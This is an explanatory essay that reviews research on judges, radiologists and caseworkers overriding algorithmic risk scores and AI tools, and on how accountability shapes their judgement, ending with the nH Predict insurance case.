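A judge who gives reasons and faces appeal can still make worse decisions than the risk score she overrides. The case for letting her override it depends on her often knowing something relevant that the score leaves out, such as a cousin's move to another state, and being able to tell such facts from a bad feeling about a man's face. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in courts, hospitals, a child-welfare office and a university. In one American city, about one judge in ten improved on the algorithm by overriding it, and the rest did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. In a Wisconsin county, by contrast, the judge seems to have done better than the tool.

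### The missing outcomes

Court records show how people behave on release only for those whom judges released. If a judge releases a man against the tool's recommendation, the county eventually learns whether he came back to court, but if she jails a man the tool would have released, nobody learns how he would have behaved. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) call this the *selective labels problem* in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

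Human overrides can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose an algorithm has identical information about two men and recommends releasing both. The judge releases the one whose employer came to court to vouch for him, and jails the one who threatened a witness in the corridor. The released man stays out of trouble. An analyst who assumes that the jailed man would have done the same will credit the algorithm with two safe releases, although the jailed man was dangerous and only the judge knew it.

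Judges also have aims besides prediction. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, point out that a judge may care about racial inequity, or about violent crime more than crime in general. She may also predict as well as the tool and still jail fewer people, because she thinks a wrong detention is worse than the county's threshold implies. Police will then rearrest more of the people she releases, but that reflects her values and is little evidence of how well she predicts. To assess her predictions separately from her values, researchers compare her with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants.

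### Learning from strict and lenient judges

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Over enough cases, each judge sees roughly the same mix of defendants, so differences in their results come from the judges themselves.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of her 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of his. The court knows how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release, so an analyst can have an algorithm pick ten of them to jail hypothetically and count the rearrests among the other 80. If police rearrested 12 of these 80, against 15 of the 80 the strict judge released, the algorithm made better choices than he did about whom to jail. The analyst doesn't have to guess how anyone in jail would have behaved. But this method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge did, so it cannot show what would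 happen if the algorithm released some of the ten people she jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues used random assignment, along with other methods, to estimate how an algorithm would perform in the judges' place. In their simulation, crime fell by up to 24.8 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or the jail population fell by up to 42.0 per cent with no increase in crime. Violent crime fell too, and the algorithm could achieve such gains while jailing fewer African-American and Hispanic defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the algorithm as a series of decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it, which makes it far more complex than the scores most courts use. The simulation replaces the judges, so it doesn't show what would happen if they received the recommendations and could reject them.

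Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could do exactly that. They deal with the missing outcomes by extrapolating, in three steps:

1. They take all defendants whose risk score is at or below some cutoff. Suppose three judges release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of this group, and that 10, 11 and 12 per cent of those they release go on to miss court or be arrested. A line through these points reaches 13 per cent at full release, which is the estimate for an algorithm that sends the whole group home.
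2. They repeat this for many cutoffs, so that each judge can be matched with an algorithm that releases as many people as she does. If the group in the example makes up 75 per cent of all defendants, they compare its 13 per cent with the record of a judge who releases 75 per cent of everyone. If 15 per cent of the people she releases miss court or are arrested, she has done two points worse than the algorithm.
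3. They count how many judges did better and worse than their matched algorithm, allowing for chance.

The extrapolation is the weakest part, because it uses the behaviour of people whom judges released to estimate how those they jailed would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with different curves, and with a version that extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge and puts upper and lower limits on the rest.

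### One judge in ten

Between October 2016 and March 2020, judges in a large mid-Atlantic city rejected 12 per cent of an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain them, according to NBER's 2024 summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Angelova and colleagues found that misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, was on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher than it would have been had the algorithm decided alone at the same release rates. The judges could not easily justify the difference by citing other aims, because the law there required them to consider only the risk of misconduct.

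About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the remaining 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to reject.

These better judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They were similar to their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience, and some were strict while others were lenient. The one notable difference in background was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

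The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. To show this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. It reproduced a judge's habits without her private information or the effects of her bad days. The better judges outperformed this second algorithm, so whatever it lacked was helping them, while the weaker judges did worse than it did.

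The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and they set money bail more often. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After one of them heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, that judge's release rate fell by as much as about 12 percentage points, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The better judges showed no such pattern. In a survey, the weaker judges put far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones emphasized mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

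This is strong evidence that the value of discretion depends on who exercises it, though it comes from one city and one tool.

### A trial in Wisconsin

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment on the PSA, the formula whose scores the judge in the running example receives, rather than relying on random assignment of judges as a substitute. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not see which was coming next. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family. The published analysis covers 1,891 cases from the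 first year.

The judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which costs nothing and requires a written promise to return. The table shows the share of cases in which the judge departed from the tool's recommendation, calculated from counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report.

| The tool recommended | Judge had not seen the recommendation | Judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
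| Cash bail | 57% (195 of 344) | 48% (162 of 335) |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge a little more likely to agree with it, but the judge still rejected nearly half the recommendations for cash bail. That is close to the override rate in the city Angelova studied.

The trial also has missing outcomes, because a defendant who cannot pay cash bail stays in jail. But random assignment makes the share of defendants who would return to court on a signature bond about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to three more of these reliable defendants in one group than in the other, she must have wrongly demanded cash from three fewer, however many reliable defendants there were in total.

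The results were almost the same with and without the scores. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group. Of these defendants, 218 missed a court date in the group without scores and 221 did in the group with them. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. However, a rough calculation from these counts gives a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points on the judge's error rate for missed court dates, so an improvement as large as the one available in Angelova's city would probably have gone unnoticed.

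Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the tool would have done alone. The study had no group of defendants for whom the tool alone decided bail, so they could only calculate the best and worst possible results for the cases where the tool and the judge disagreed. They still found that, for missed court dates and new violent crime, the tool alone made significantly more errors than the judge did, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble without it.

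The PSA has since gone through a second randomised trial, in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses the data to assess and improve the formula. The paper also notes that a defendant whom the judge releases may stay in jail anyway, for instance because he violated the terms of an earlier release or because immigration officials want to deport him. This complicates all such research, because he then has no chance to miss court or commit a crime, whatever the tool or the judge predicted.

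### Sentencing, child welfare and admissions

Virginia gave its judges risk scores to use when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, as summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). But judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time, and the gains in public safety that the designers had expected did not appear. Youth tends to raise predicted risk, but many people think it also reduces blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may fully accept the prediction and still think a long sentence would be unjust. In that case, her override is meant to make the sentence fairer, and it doesn't make predictions more accurate.

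In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about children at risk use a score to help decide which reports need investigation. According to Lee and colleagues, Cheng and others found that the workers reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected from 20 per cent, under the tool alone, to 9 per cent. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the decisions were more accurate. Albright found that judges in Kentucky, by contrast, overrode recommendations in ways that were harsher on Black defendants.

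De-Arteaga and colleagues provide better evidence that such workers can see what a tool misses. Some of the scores the workers saw misestimated the risk, and the workers were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. They must have had other information about the families suggesting that the scores were wrong. Noticing a tool's errors is a different skill from improving on a tool that works properly, which most of the judges in Angelova's city failed to do.

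Lee and colleagues ran their own experiment at a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that were about equally accurate but put more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officer saw. Applicants who got the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted. This result eases the worry that arbitrary choices by designers will decide people's futures. But officers who ignored the scores completely would have produced the same result, so the university has little reason to think the scores improved its decisions. The experiment also cannot show whether the officers chose well, because there is no agreed measure of a correct admission.

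The results of hiring decisions can be measured. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations ended up with worse hires.

### Radiologists who overrule the AI

In a study cited in the World Economic Forum's article, radiologists were right in nearly nine of every ten disagreements with an AI tool, which seems to contradict the evidence from bail. The article does not name the study, but the description matches one at Northwell Health, an American hospital network. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the Northwell study covered 32,501 scans for blood clots in the lungs over 18 months, and that the radiologists and the software agreed on 97.8 per cent of them.

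The share of disagreements in which the radiologists were right is less certain than the article suggests. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, which covers a presentation of what appear to be the same 32,501 scans, says they were right in 545 of 708 disagreements, or 77 per cent. The two accounts also give slightly different rates of agreement, so the researchers may have reclassified some scans in between. Both figures favour the radiologists, but neither counts the clots that the radiologist and the AI both missed, because those cases were not disagreements.

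Other hospitals have had different results. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared radiologists' reports on 3,316 patients with an AI algorithm's output. The radiologists missed 60 clots and the AI missed 23. They disagreed about 95 patients, and since the AI made only 25 errors in total, it must have been right about at least 70 of them. This is nearly the reverse of the Northwell result, possibly because a retrospective comparison counts every disagreement, including clots that a radiologist would have accepted at once if the AI had pointed them out. When radiologists see the alert before they report, they can correct those oversights, and the remaining disagreements are ones where they looked again and still had a reason to object.

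*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* suggests that a person and a machine can do better together than either does alone, provided they make different mistakes. Across three centres, the AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and radiologists working with the AI made 7. Most of the AI's errors were false alarms, which a radiologist can often dismiss, such as a lymph node mistaken for a clot. More than half of the radiologists' errors were missed clots, which an alert can bring to their attention.

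### Why the results differ

Human overrides can improve decisions partly because some tools are not very accurate. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid asked 400 people online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of real defendants. They were right 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for the risk assessment tool COMPAS. That small difference leaves a lot of room for a judge to improve on the tool. In medicine, *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* found that more than half of one tool's outputs conflicted completely with radiologists' reports that other experts had checked, so a hospital would be foolish to make that tool's output binding.

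A single AI product can be more accurate on some findings than on others. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* examined findings that AI software flagged but radiologists at a British hospital trust did not report. Blinded reviewers agreed with the software on 46 per cent of these emphysema findings, but on only 11.5 per cent of the clots. Radiologists there would be right to dismiss most of the extra clots the software flags, but should be slower to dismiss its extra emphysema findings.

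The information available to the person matters too, but more information does not always lead to better decisions. The judge in Dane County read a police officer's account of each arrest, which the formula could not do. Most judges in Angelova's city also knew things that the algorithm didn't, and that information made their decisions worse. A radiologist can check the spot that the AI has marked on the scan, whereas a judge cannot check a prediction about what a defendant will do.

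Much of the difference between the two bail studies' results probably comes from how they measured performance. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same number of people. The main comparison in Dane County did not match the numbers this way. The tool there recommended cash bail for about 36 per cent of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25 per cent, and the researchers' error rate counts an unnecessary demand for cash as equal to a wrong release. Only about 6 per cent of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. When an outcome is this rare, demanding cash from more people will nearly always produce more errors by this measure. Giving everyone a signature bond would almost certainly have produced fewer errors than either the judge or the tool.

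The tool in Dane County may therefore have done worse than the judge because the county's table was too strict, even if the tool's formula ranked defendants as well as the judge did. In their earlier analysis, Imai and colleagues similarly concluded that the recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless a new crime is very harmful. If so, the county could get part of the benefit of the judge's overrides by moving the threshold. It would still need to compare the judge and the tool at equal release rates to find out whether the judge also ranks defendants better.

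### What changes with newer AI systems

Most of this evidence concerns simple formulas. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal justice agency, the Pennsylvania parole board, that had deployed an advanced machine-learning model to predict crime. A large language model, unlike a simple formula, can read the police officer's account, the defence lawyer's letter and a transcript of the hearing. If someone wrote down that the cousin had moved away, the model could take that into account, and the judge's advantage would be limited to information that never reaches the file.

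The model might still use the extra material badly. An officer's hostile wording might sway it, much as a defendant's face might sway a judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model on the Dane County cases and found that it, too, would have done worse than the judge. But their paper dates from October 2024, so the result is weak evidence about models released since. They also tested the model as a replacement for the judge, not as an adviser to her.

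Advice from a language model may also affect people differently than a score does, because it can give the judge a page of argument instead of a number. A bad argument might be easier to catch than a bad number, because she can check its claims against the file. Or it might persuade her to drop a sound objection. Experiments with numerical scores cannot show which is more common.

Hospital software for finding blood clots is closer to current AI than a bail formula is, because it uses neural networks trained on thousands of scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at one large health system, including the years after such a tool was introduced. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12 per cent. They may have learned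 that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, which would be automation bias. Patients' death rates were roughly unchanged, which is evidence against severe harm but does not show which explanation is right.

### Deciding who may override

Based on the figures from the city Angelova studied, making the score binding would reduce misconduct on average compared with leaving every judge free to reject it, though it would also prevent the best tenth of the judges from doing better than the score. A court could compromise by letting only those judges override it, but they are hard to identify.

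Experience is a poor guide to who judges well, although the World Economic Forum's article argues that the ability to make high-stakes decisions peaks between the ages of 55 and 65. The better and worse judges in the city Angelova studied had spent similar numbers of years on the job, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear relationship between a radiologist's experience and how often she agreed with the AI. A court could exclude former police officers, but that would penalise people for their background when some of them may judge well.

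A manager can't tell from the override rate alone whether a radiologist is examining the AI's advice carefully. In a study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, and others accepted nearly all of them. The researchers also measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alerts to look at them. Those who looked at about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the AI most, 91 per cent of the time. Those who looked at very few and those who looked at nearly half both agreed 81 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that those who looked at very few were bypassing the AI, while those who looked at nearly half were examining it closely.

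The remaining way to tell who overrides well is by results, which take a long time to accumulate. Misconduct in the city Angelova and colleagues studied averaged about 16 per cent. If a court there assessed a hundred judges on 400 released defendants each, and every judge's true misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, about ten judges would appear to beat the algorithm by luck alone. Angelova and colleagues allowed for chance when they counted the better judges, but a court that only ranked its judges would promote the lucky ones. In radiology, results would take even longer to accumulate. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study each read about ten of these scans a month, so one who disagreed with the AI on one scan in twenty would override it about six times a year.

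Assessing kinds of override may be more practical than assessing individual judges. If judges record the fact each override is based on, a court can pool the results from all its judges and learn much sooner that an out-of-state address is a bad reason for jail, or that a place in a drug treatment programme is a good reason for release. It can then teach the useful reasons to every judge, add them to the tool, and require a second opinion for reasons with a poor record. Angelova and colleagues make a similar proposal, to teach judges to consider whether a defendant can afford bail. However, judges may write down a respectable reason for a decision they made on instinct.

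There are two reasons to keep some overrides even where most judges do worse than the tool. First, a person can notice when the tool breaks, and an average taken while it is working properly leaves out the value of this. If the scores had been binding, the child-welfare workers who distrusted wrong scores would have had to act on them. Second, a binding score would be very hard to check. Everyone above the cutoff would be in jail, so nobody would find out how they would have behaved at home, and no lenient judges could release some of them and supply the missing outcomes.

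## Accountability and its effect on judgement

A court that makes its judges write down a reason each time they override an AI recommendation still needs somebody to read the reasons and ask about them. Having to answer for a decision sometimes makes people decide more carefully, as many proposals for keeping people in charge of AI assume. But it can also teach a judge that following the recommendation is the safest choice. The effect depends largely on who asks the questions and what they ask about.

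### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compares "accountability", as people now tend to use it, to a dustbin full of good intentions. He defines it more narrowly as a relation between an *actor* and a *forum*, in which the actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

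The actor can be a person, such as the bail judge, or an organisation, such as the court she works for. The forum must be a particular person or body, such as a higher court, a chief judge or a journalist. "The public" does not qualify, because no one in particular is there to ask follow-up questions. The forum need not be the actor's boss. For example, a court can review a minister's decision even though it did not appoint him and cannot give him orders.

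The actor must also have a duty to explain. Interviews that a judge gives by choice are publicity and don't meet this condition. The actor has to supply facts about what she did and, particularly when something has gone wrong, her reasons. The forum must be able to question her about both before it approves or condemns her conduct.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences or only explanation and debate. Bovens thinks that an actor who faces no possible consequences is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without being able to punish anyone, and because a forum may also reward. He also counts the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras as a consequence. Including discomfort makes the definition looser than it looks. If a panel of retired judges sent the bail judge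 letters about her decisions, and she was free to ignore them, we would need to know how much the letters embarrassed her to say whether she was accountable to the panel.

Decision-makers give an account of a decision after they have made it. A county that consults defendants' families before it adopts a new decision table is inviting participation, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability. But a judge who expects to be questioned later may decide differently, and this anticipation is the main way accountability could improve the decision itself.

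When a company calls itself accountable, it usually means that it is open, fair and willing to admit mistakes. Political scientists call this accountability as a *virtue*, to distinguish it from accountability as a *mechanism*, which is the relation Bovens defines. Either can exist without the other. A judge with no court above her may still explain her decisions scrupulously, and a cynical judge may be subject to a strict court of appeal. An outsider can check for the mechanism by identifying the forum and its powers. Checking for the virtue is harder because people disagree about what counts as virtuous conduct in an official.

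### Four ideas people confuse with accountability

Accountability often occurs with responsibility, liability, transparency and control, so people can easily mistake one for proof of another. For each of the five, the table gives an invented case in which it is present without the other four.

| Idea | Meaning | A case where it stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Having to explain and justify conduct to a forum | A new head of pretrial services must defend a tool her predecessor bought, in a closed meeting of a board that can dismiss her. She cannot change the contract. |
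| Responsibility | Deserving praise or blame for what happened | A designer knew that his formula overstated the risk of young defendants, told nobody, and died before anyone noticed. |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty | An insurer pays when the county loses a lawsuit over a wrongful detention. |
| Transparency | Outsiders being able to see how something works | A company published its full formula and then went out of business. |
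| Control | Being able to change the result | Someone set up a clerk's login wrongly, so that she could change the tool's threshold. She has no idea. |

Accountability is probably most often confused with transparency. Bovens calls open government an important prerequisite for accountability because a forum needs information, but publishing a formula does not give anyone the job of asking about it. The head of pretrial services, by contrast, has a forum, and it may punish her for something she could not have prevented.

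### Blame with nowhere to go, and blame in the wrong place

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that it acquired from data and that nobody wrote down.
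3. So neither its maker nor its operator can predict and control it well enough.
4. So for some of the harm it does, nobody is responsible.

This barely applies to the Public Safety Assessment, because a clerk can add up its nine weights by hand. It applies more strongly to a language model that reads the whole case file, because its developers cannot list in advance how it will interpret each file.

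The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in 2019 how blame after a disaster tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that deforms to protect the driver, except that here the operator is harmed and the technology and its builders are protected. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the light meant that the valve was closed, and they received much of the blame.

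A human reviewer who has two minutes per case and cannot see how the tool works is in a similar position. The bail judge is better off, since she hears from two lawyers and can refuse the recommendation. But a newspaper will probably still name her rather than whoever set the threshold.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, replied in 2015 that responsibility gaps are not inevitable, because they depend on the arrangements people make. A dog's owner cannot predict everything it will do, but the law can still make her pay when it bites someone. Similarly, a county chooses to use an unpredictable system in its courtroom, and it can decide beforehand who must explain the threshold, who must compare the predictions with what defendants went on to do, and who may suspend the tool. With these duties assigned, somebody may still be answerable for having used the system, even if Matthias's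 third step is true of any single output.

This seems right about most real cases, but it works better for accountability and liability than for blame. A county can decide by ordinance who must explain and who must pay, but not who deserves blame. If a system did something that no careful person could have foreseen, perhaps nobody does. Assigning a duty can also create a crumple zone on purpose if the county names an official but gives her no power over the tool, so the duty has to come with the information and authority to carry it out.

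### When having to explain improves thinking

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability in 1999 and found that it does not reliably improve people's thinking. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it, which saves them the effort of thinking the question through. If they make a decision and only then learn that they must explain it, they tend to spend their effort defending it.

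Accountability was most likely to prompt more self-critical thinking when people learned of it before forming an opinion and did not know the audience's views. The audience also had to be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, value accuracy, and care about how people reached the decision rather than about a particular outcome.

The last condition separates *process accountability* from *outcome accountability*. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people had to decide whether to put more money into a failing product. Those who expected to be judged on how they decided were less inclined to do so than those who expected to be judged on the results. People who must answer for the result have a reason to keep hoping that the first investment pays off, while those who must answer for the process have a reason to look at the alternatives.

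Luck makes outcome accountability especially awkward in bail decisions. If a judge releases ten people who each have a 10 per cent chance of rearrest, the chance that police will rearrest at least one of them is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). All ten releases may have been sound, but a forum that looks only at results will probably still blame her, and she can avoid that only by jailing people.

Accountability can worsen judgement even when it makes people try harder. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to everything, including irrelevant details, and so made worse predictions. The weaker judges in the city that Angelova and her colleagues studied already gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. Asking them to think harder, without telling them which facts are predictive, might make this worse. Most of the accountability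 experiments also took place in laboratories, where participants had much less to lose than judges do.

### Students, pilots and automated aids

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. In an experiment published in 1999, students watched gauges during a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that pointed out problems. When the aid missed a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one.

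In a follow-up study in 2000, researchers tested the effect of accountability. Students again did simulated flight tasks with an aid that sometimes missed a problem and sometimes recommended an action that the gauges contradicted. Some students were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Others were accountable for something narrower, such as their speed, or for nothing. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability reduced these errors only when it covered something that careful checking improves.

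The students' result was not clearly repeated with professionals. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* presents experiments with students and commercial pilots as parallel tests of the same idea. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that holding pilots accountable in a simulator did not significantly change their performance. When they went back to the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence than the students' result because the researchers did not randomly assign the feeling of accountability, and pilots may feel accountable because they are already careful. An experimenter's questions may also have added little for pilots, who already answer to an airline and a regulator, whereas the students had no similar accountability beforehand.

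Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites a 2017 experiment by Shah and Bliss as another in which accountability raised performance, but notes that there is little research. No one seems to have repeated the 2000 experiment with a current language model as the aid. This would be worth doing because the old aids gave short prompts, so the students had to work out any explanation themselves, whereas a language model can write the explanation too. A judge could ask the model to justify its own recommendation and give the higher court a respectable paragraph without having thought about the case, and a court that read only the paragraph would not notice.

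### Why following is safer

The voters and newspapers that hold judges to account mainly see one kind of error, releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, because nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to study how a recommendation affects this problem. Court staff scored defendants from 0 to 24 and told the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk (a score of 13 or less). The law did not change the scoring. Judges who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

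Judges could already hear the risk level before this law, so it should have changed nothing if recommendations matter only for the information they carry. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. When Albright compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, before and after the law, the increase was 6.2 points from a base of 16 per cent.

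One complication is that the law also made judges consider the risk level, which some may have skipped before. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a tool.

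Albright argues that the recommendation shielded judges from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after being released, the judge can say that she followed the legislature's advice. She cannot say this if she departed from a harsh recommendation. Albright mentions that after a man released on low bail killed someone, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. The statistics show that recommendations do more than inform judges, but they do not show that blame is the reason. Some judges may have thought that they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing.

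If fear of blame had been making judges too harsh, this shift may have brought them closer to what they thought was right by giving them cover for leniency. But the effect is large enough to give a lot of power to whoever sets the cutoff. About 90 per cent of defendants fell below Kentucky's cutoff of 14, though only 32 per cent had been getting lenient bail. The legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 to match what judges were already doing.

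### The price of disagreeing

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, treat the recommendation as a default that a decision-maker can be penalized for leaving. As before, *W* is the harm of a wrong detention and *L* is the harm of a wrong release. A judge who cares only about these harms jails anyone whose chance of rearrest is above *W* / (*W* + *L*). They add a personal penalty, *D*, which the judge incurs if she releases someone against the tool's advice and that person is rearrested. For defendants the tool recommends jailing, her cutoff falls to *W* / (*W* + *L* + *D*).

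If all three quantities are equal, the cutoff falls from 50 per cent to 33. Suppose the tool estimates a man's risk of reoffending at 52 per cent and recommends jail, but his lawyer tells the judge that the cousin he used to offend with has left the state. The judge lowers her estimate to 40 per cent. She now believes that release is the better decision, but she jails him because his risk is still above the lower cutoff.

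McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the drawback with an example in which the judge and the tool are each given a separate random number between 0 and 1. The defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The tool recommends jail when its number is above one half. Their formulas give the following error rates when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| What the judge has | Wrongly released | Wrongly jailed | All errors |
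|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| A recommendation, no penalty for disagreeing | 6.3% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| A recommendation, penalty equal to the harm of a wrong release | 4.5% | 8.7% | 13.2% |
| A recommendation, extremely large penalty | 3.1% | 15.6% | 18.8% |

A modest penalty wastes only a little of the advice's value, but a large one wastes half of it. Wrongful releases keep falling as the penalty grows, so anyone who counted only those would conclude that the judge was improving. In this example, the judge always does better with advice than without it, but McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings a judge who fears disagreeing does worse with any recommendation than with none.

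They suggest that designers should make the tool recommend jail less often if judges are afraid to reject that advice, and should have it show "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. This gives the judge less information than a recommendation would, but leaves her free to use her own.

The model assumes that the judge uses her private information well, so anything that discourages her from acting on it does harm. But in the city Angelova studied, nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A penalty for disagreeing with the algorithm might have prevented more bad overrides than good ones there, though it would also have discouraged the judges who overrode it well.

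### Case managers and nH Predict

At one private insurer, the forum itself seems to have asked for agreement. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing-home care for older Americans with private Medicare plans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in a database and predicts how long the patient will need to stay. Case managers collect the records, run the tool and recommend either more care or an end to payment. A company doctor makes the final decision.

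Most of the public evidence about how NaviHealth assessed its case managers comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, whose 2023 articles appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. According to internal documents they obtained, the company's 2022 target was to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 per cent.

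The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. Someone with 27 patients, each projected to stay 17 days, would have 459 projected days. A 3 per cent target would leave about 14 days to spare, and a 1 per cent target fewer than 5. One case of pneumonia could use those up. Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. When patients appealed, which usually lengthened the stay, managers wanted to know what had gone wrong. A training document told staff to answer "Why would this patient be any different?" when a nurse thought a patient was not safe to leave.

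UnitedHealth says NaviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees an incentive to do so. It says that medical directors make the adverse decisions under Medicare's rules, and that the target was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. STAT's account of the pressure comes from a few former employees. The one it names, Amber Lynch, lost her job for missing paperwork deadlines as well as the length-of-stay target. The target's existence is better supported, because it appears in documents and a company spokesperson discussed it without denying it.

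If the former employees are right, these case managers were fully accountable by Bovens's definition, because their supervisors demanded explanations, questioned them, judged them and could punish them. But the supervisors asked whether they had agreed with the algorithm, so the case managers learned to agree with it. Their feedback was also uneven, because patients who stayed too long showed up in the monthly figures, but staff did not always hear what happened to those who left too soon.

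The doctor above the employees was supposed to be the safeguard, but a supervisor told them that one such doctor was not necessarily reading everything they wrote. A manager told STAT that the company was unaware of this complaint and that it trained its doctors to read the whole file.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter by a critic of the industry, traces the widely quoted "90% error rate" to their complaint. The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The 90 per cent figure cannot be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 0.2 per cent figure may matter more here, since it would mean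 that very few cases reached the forum most likely to side with the patient.

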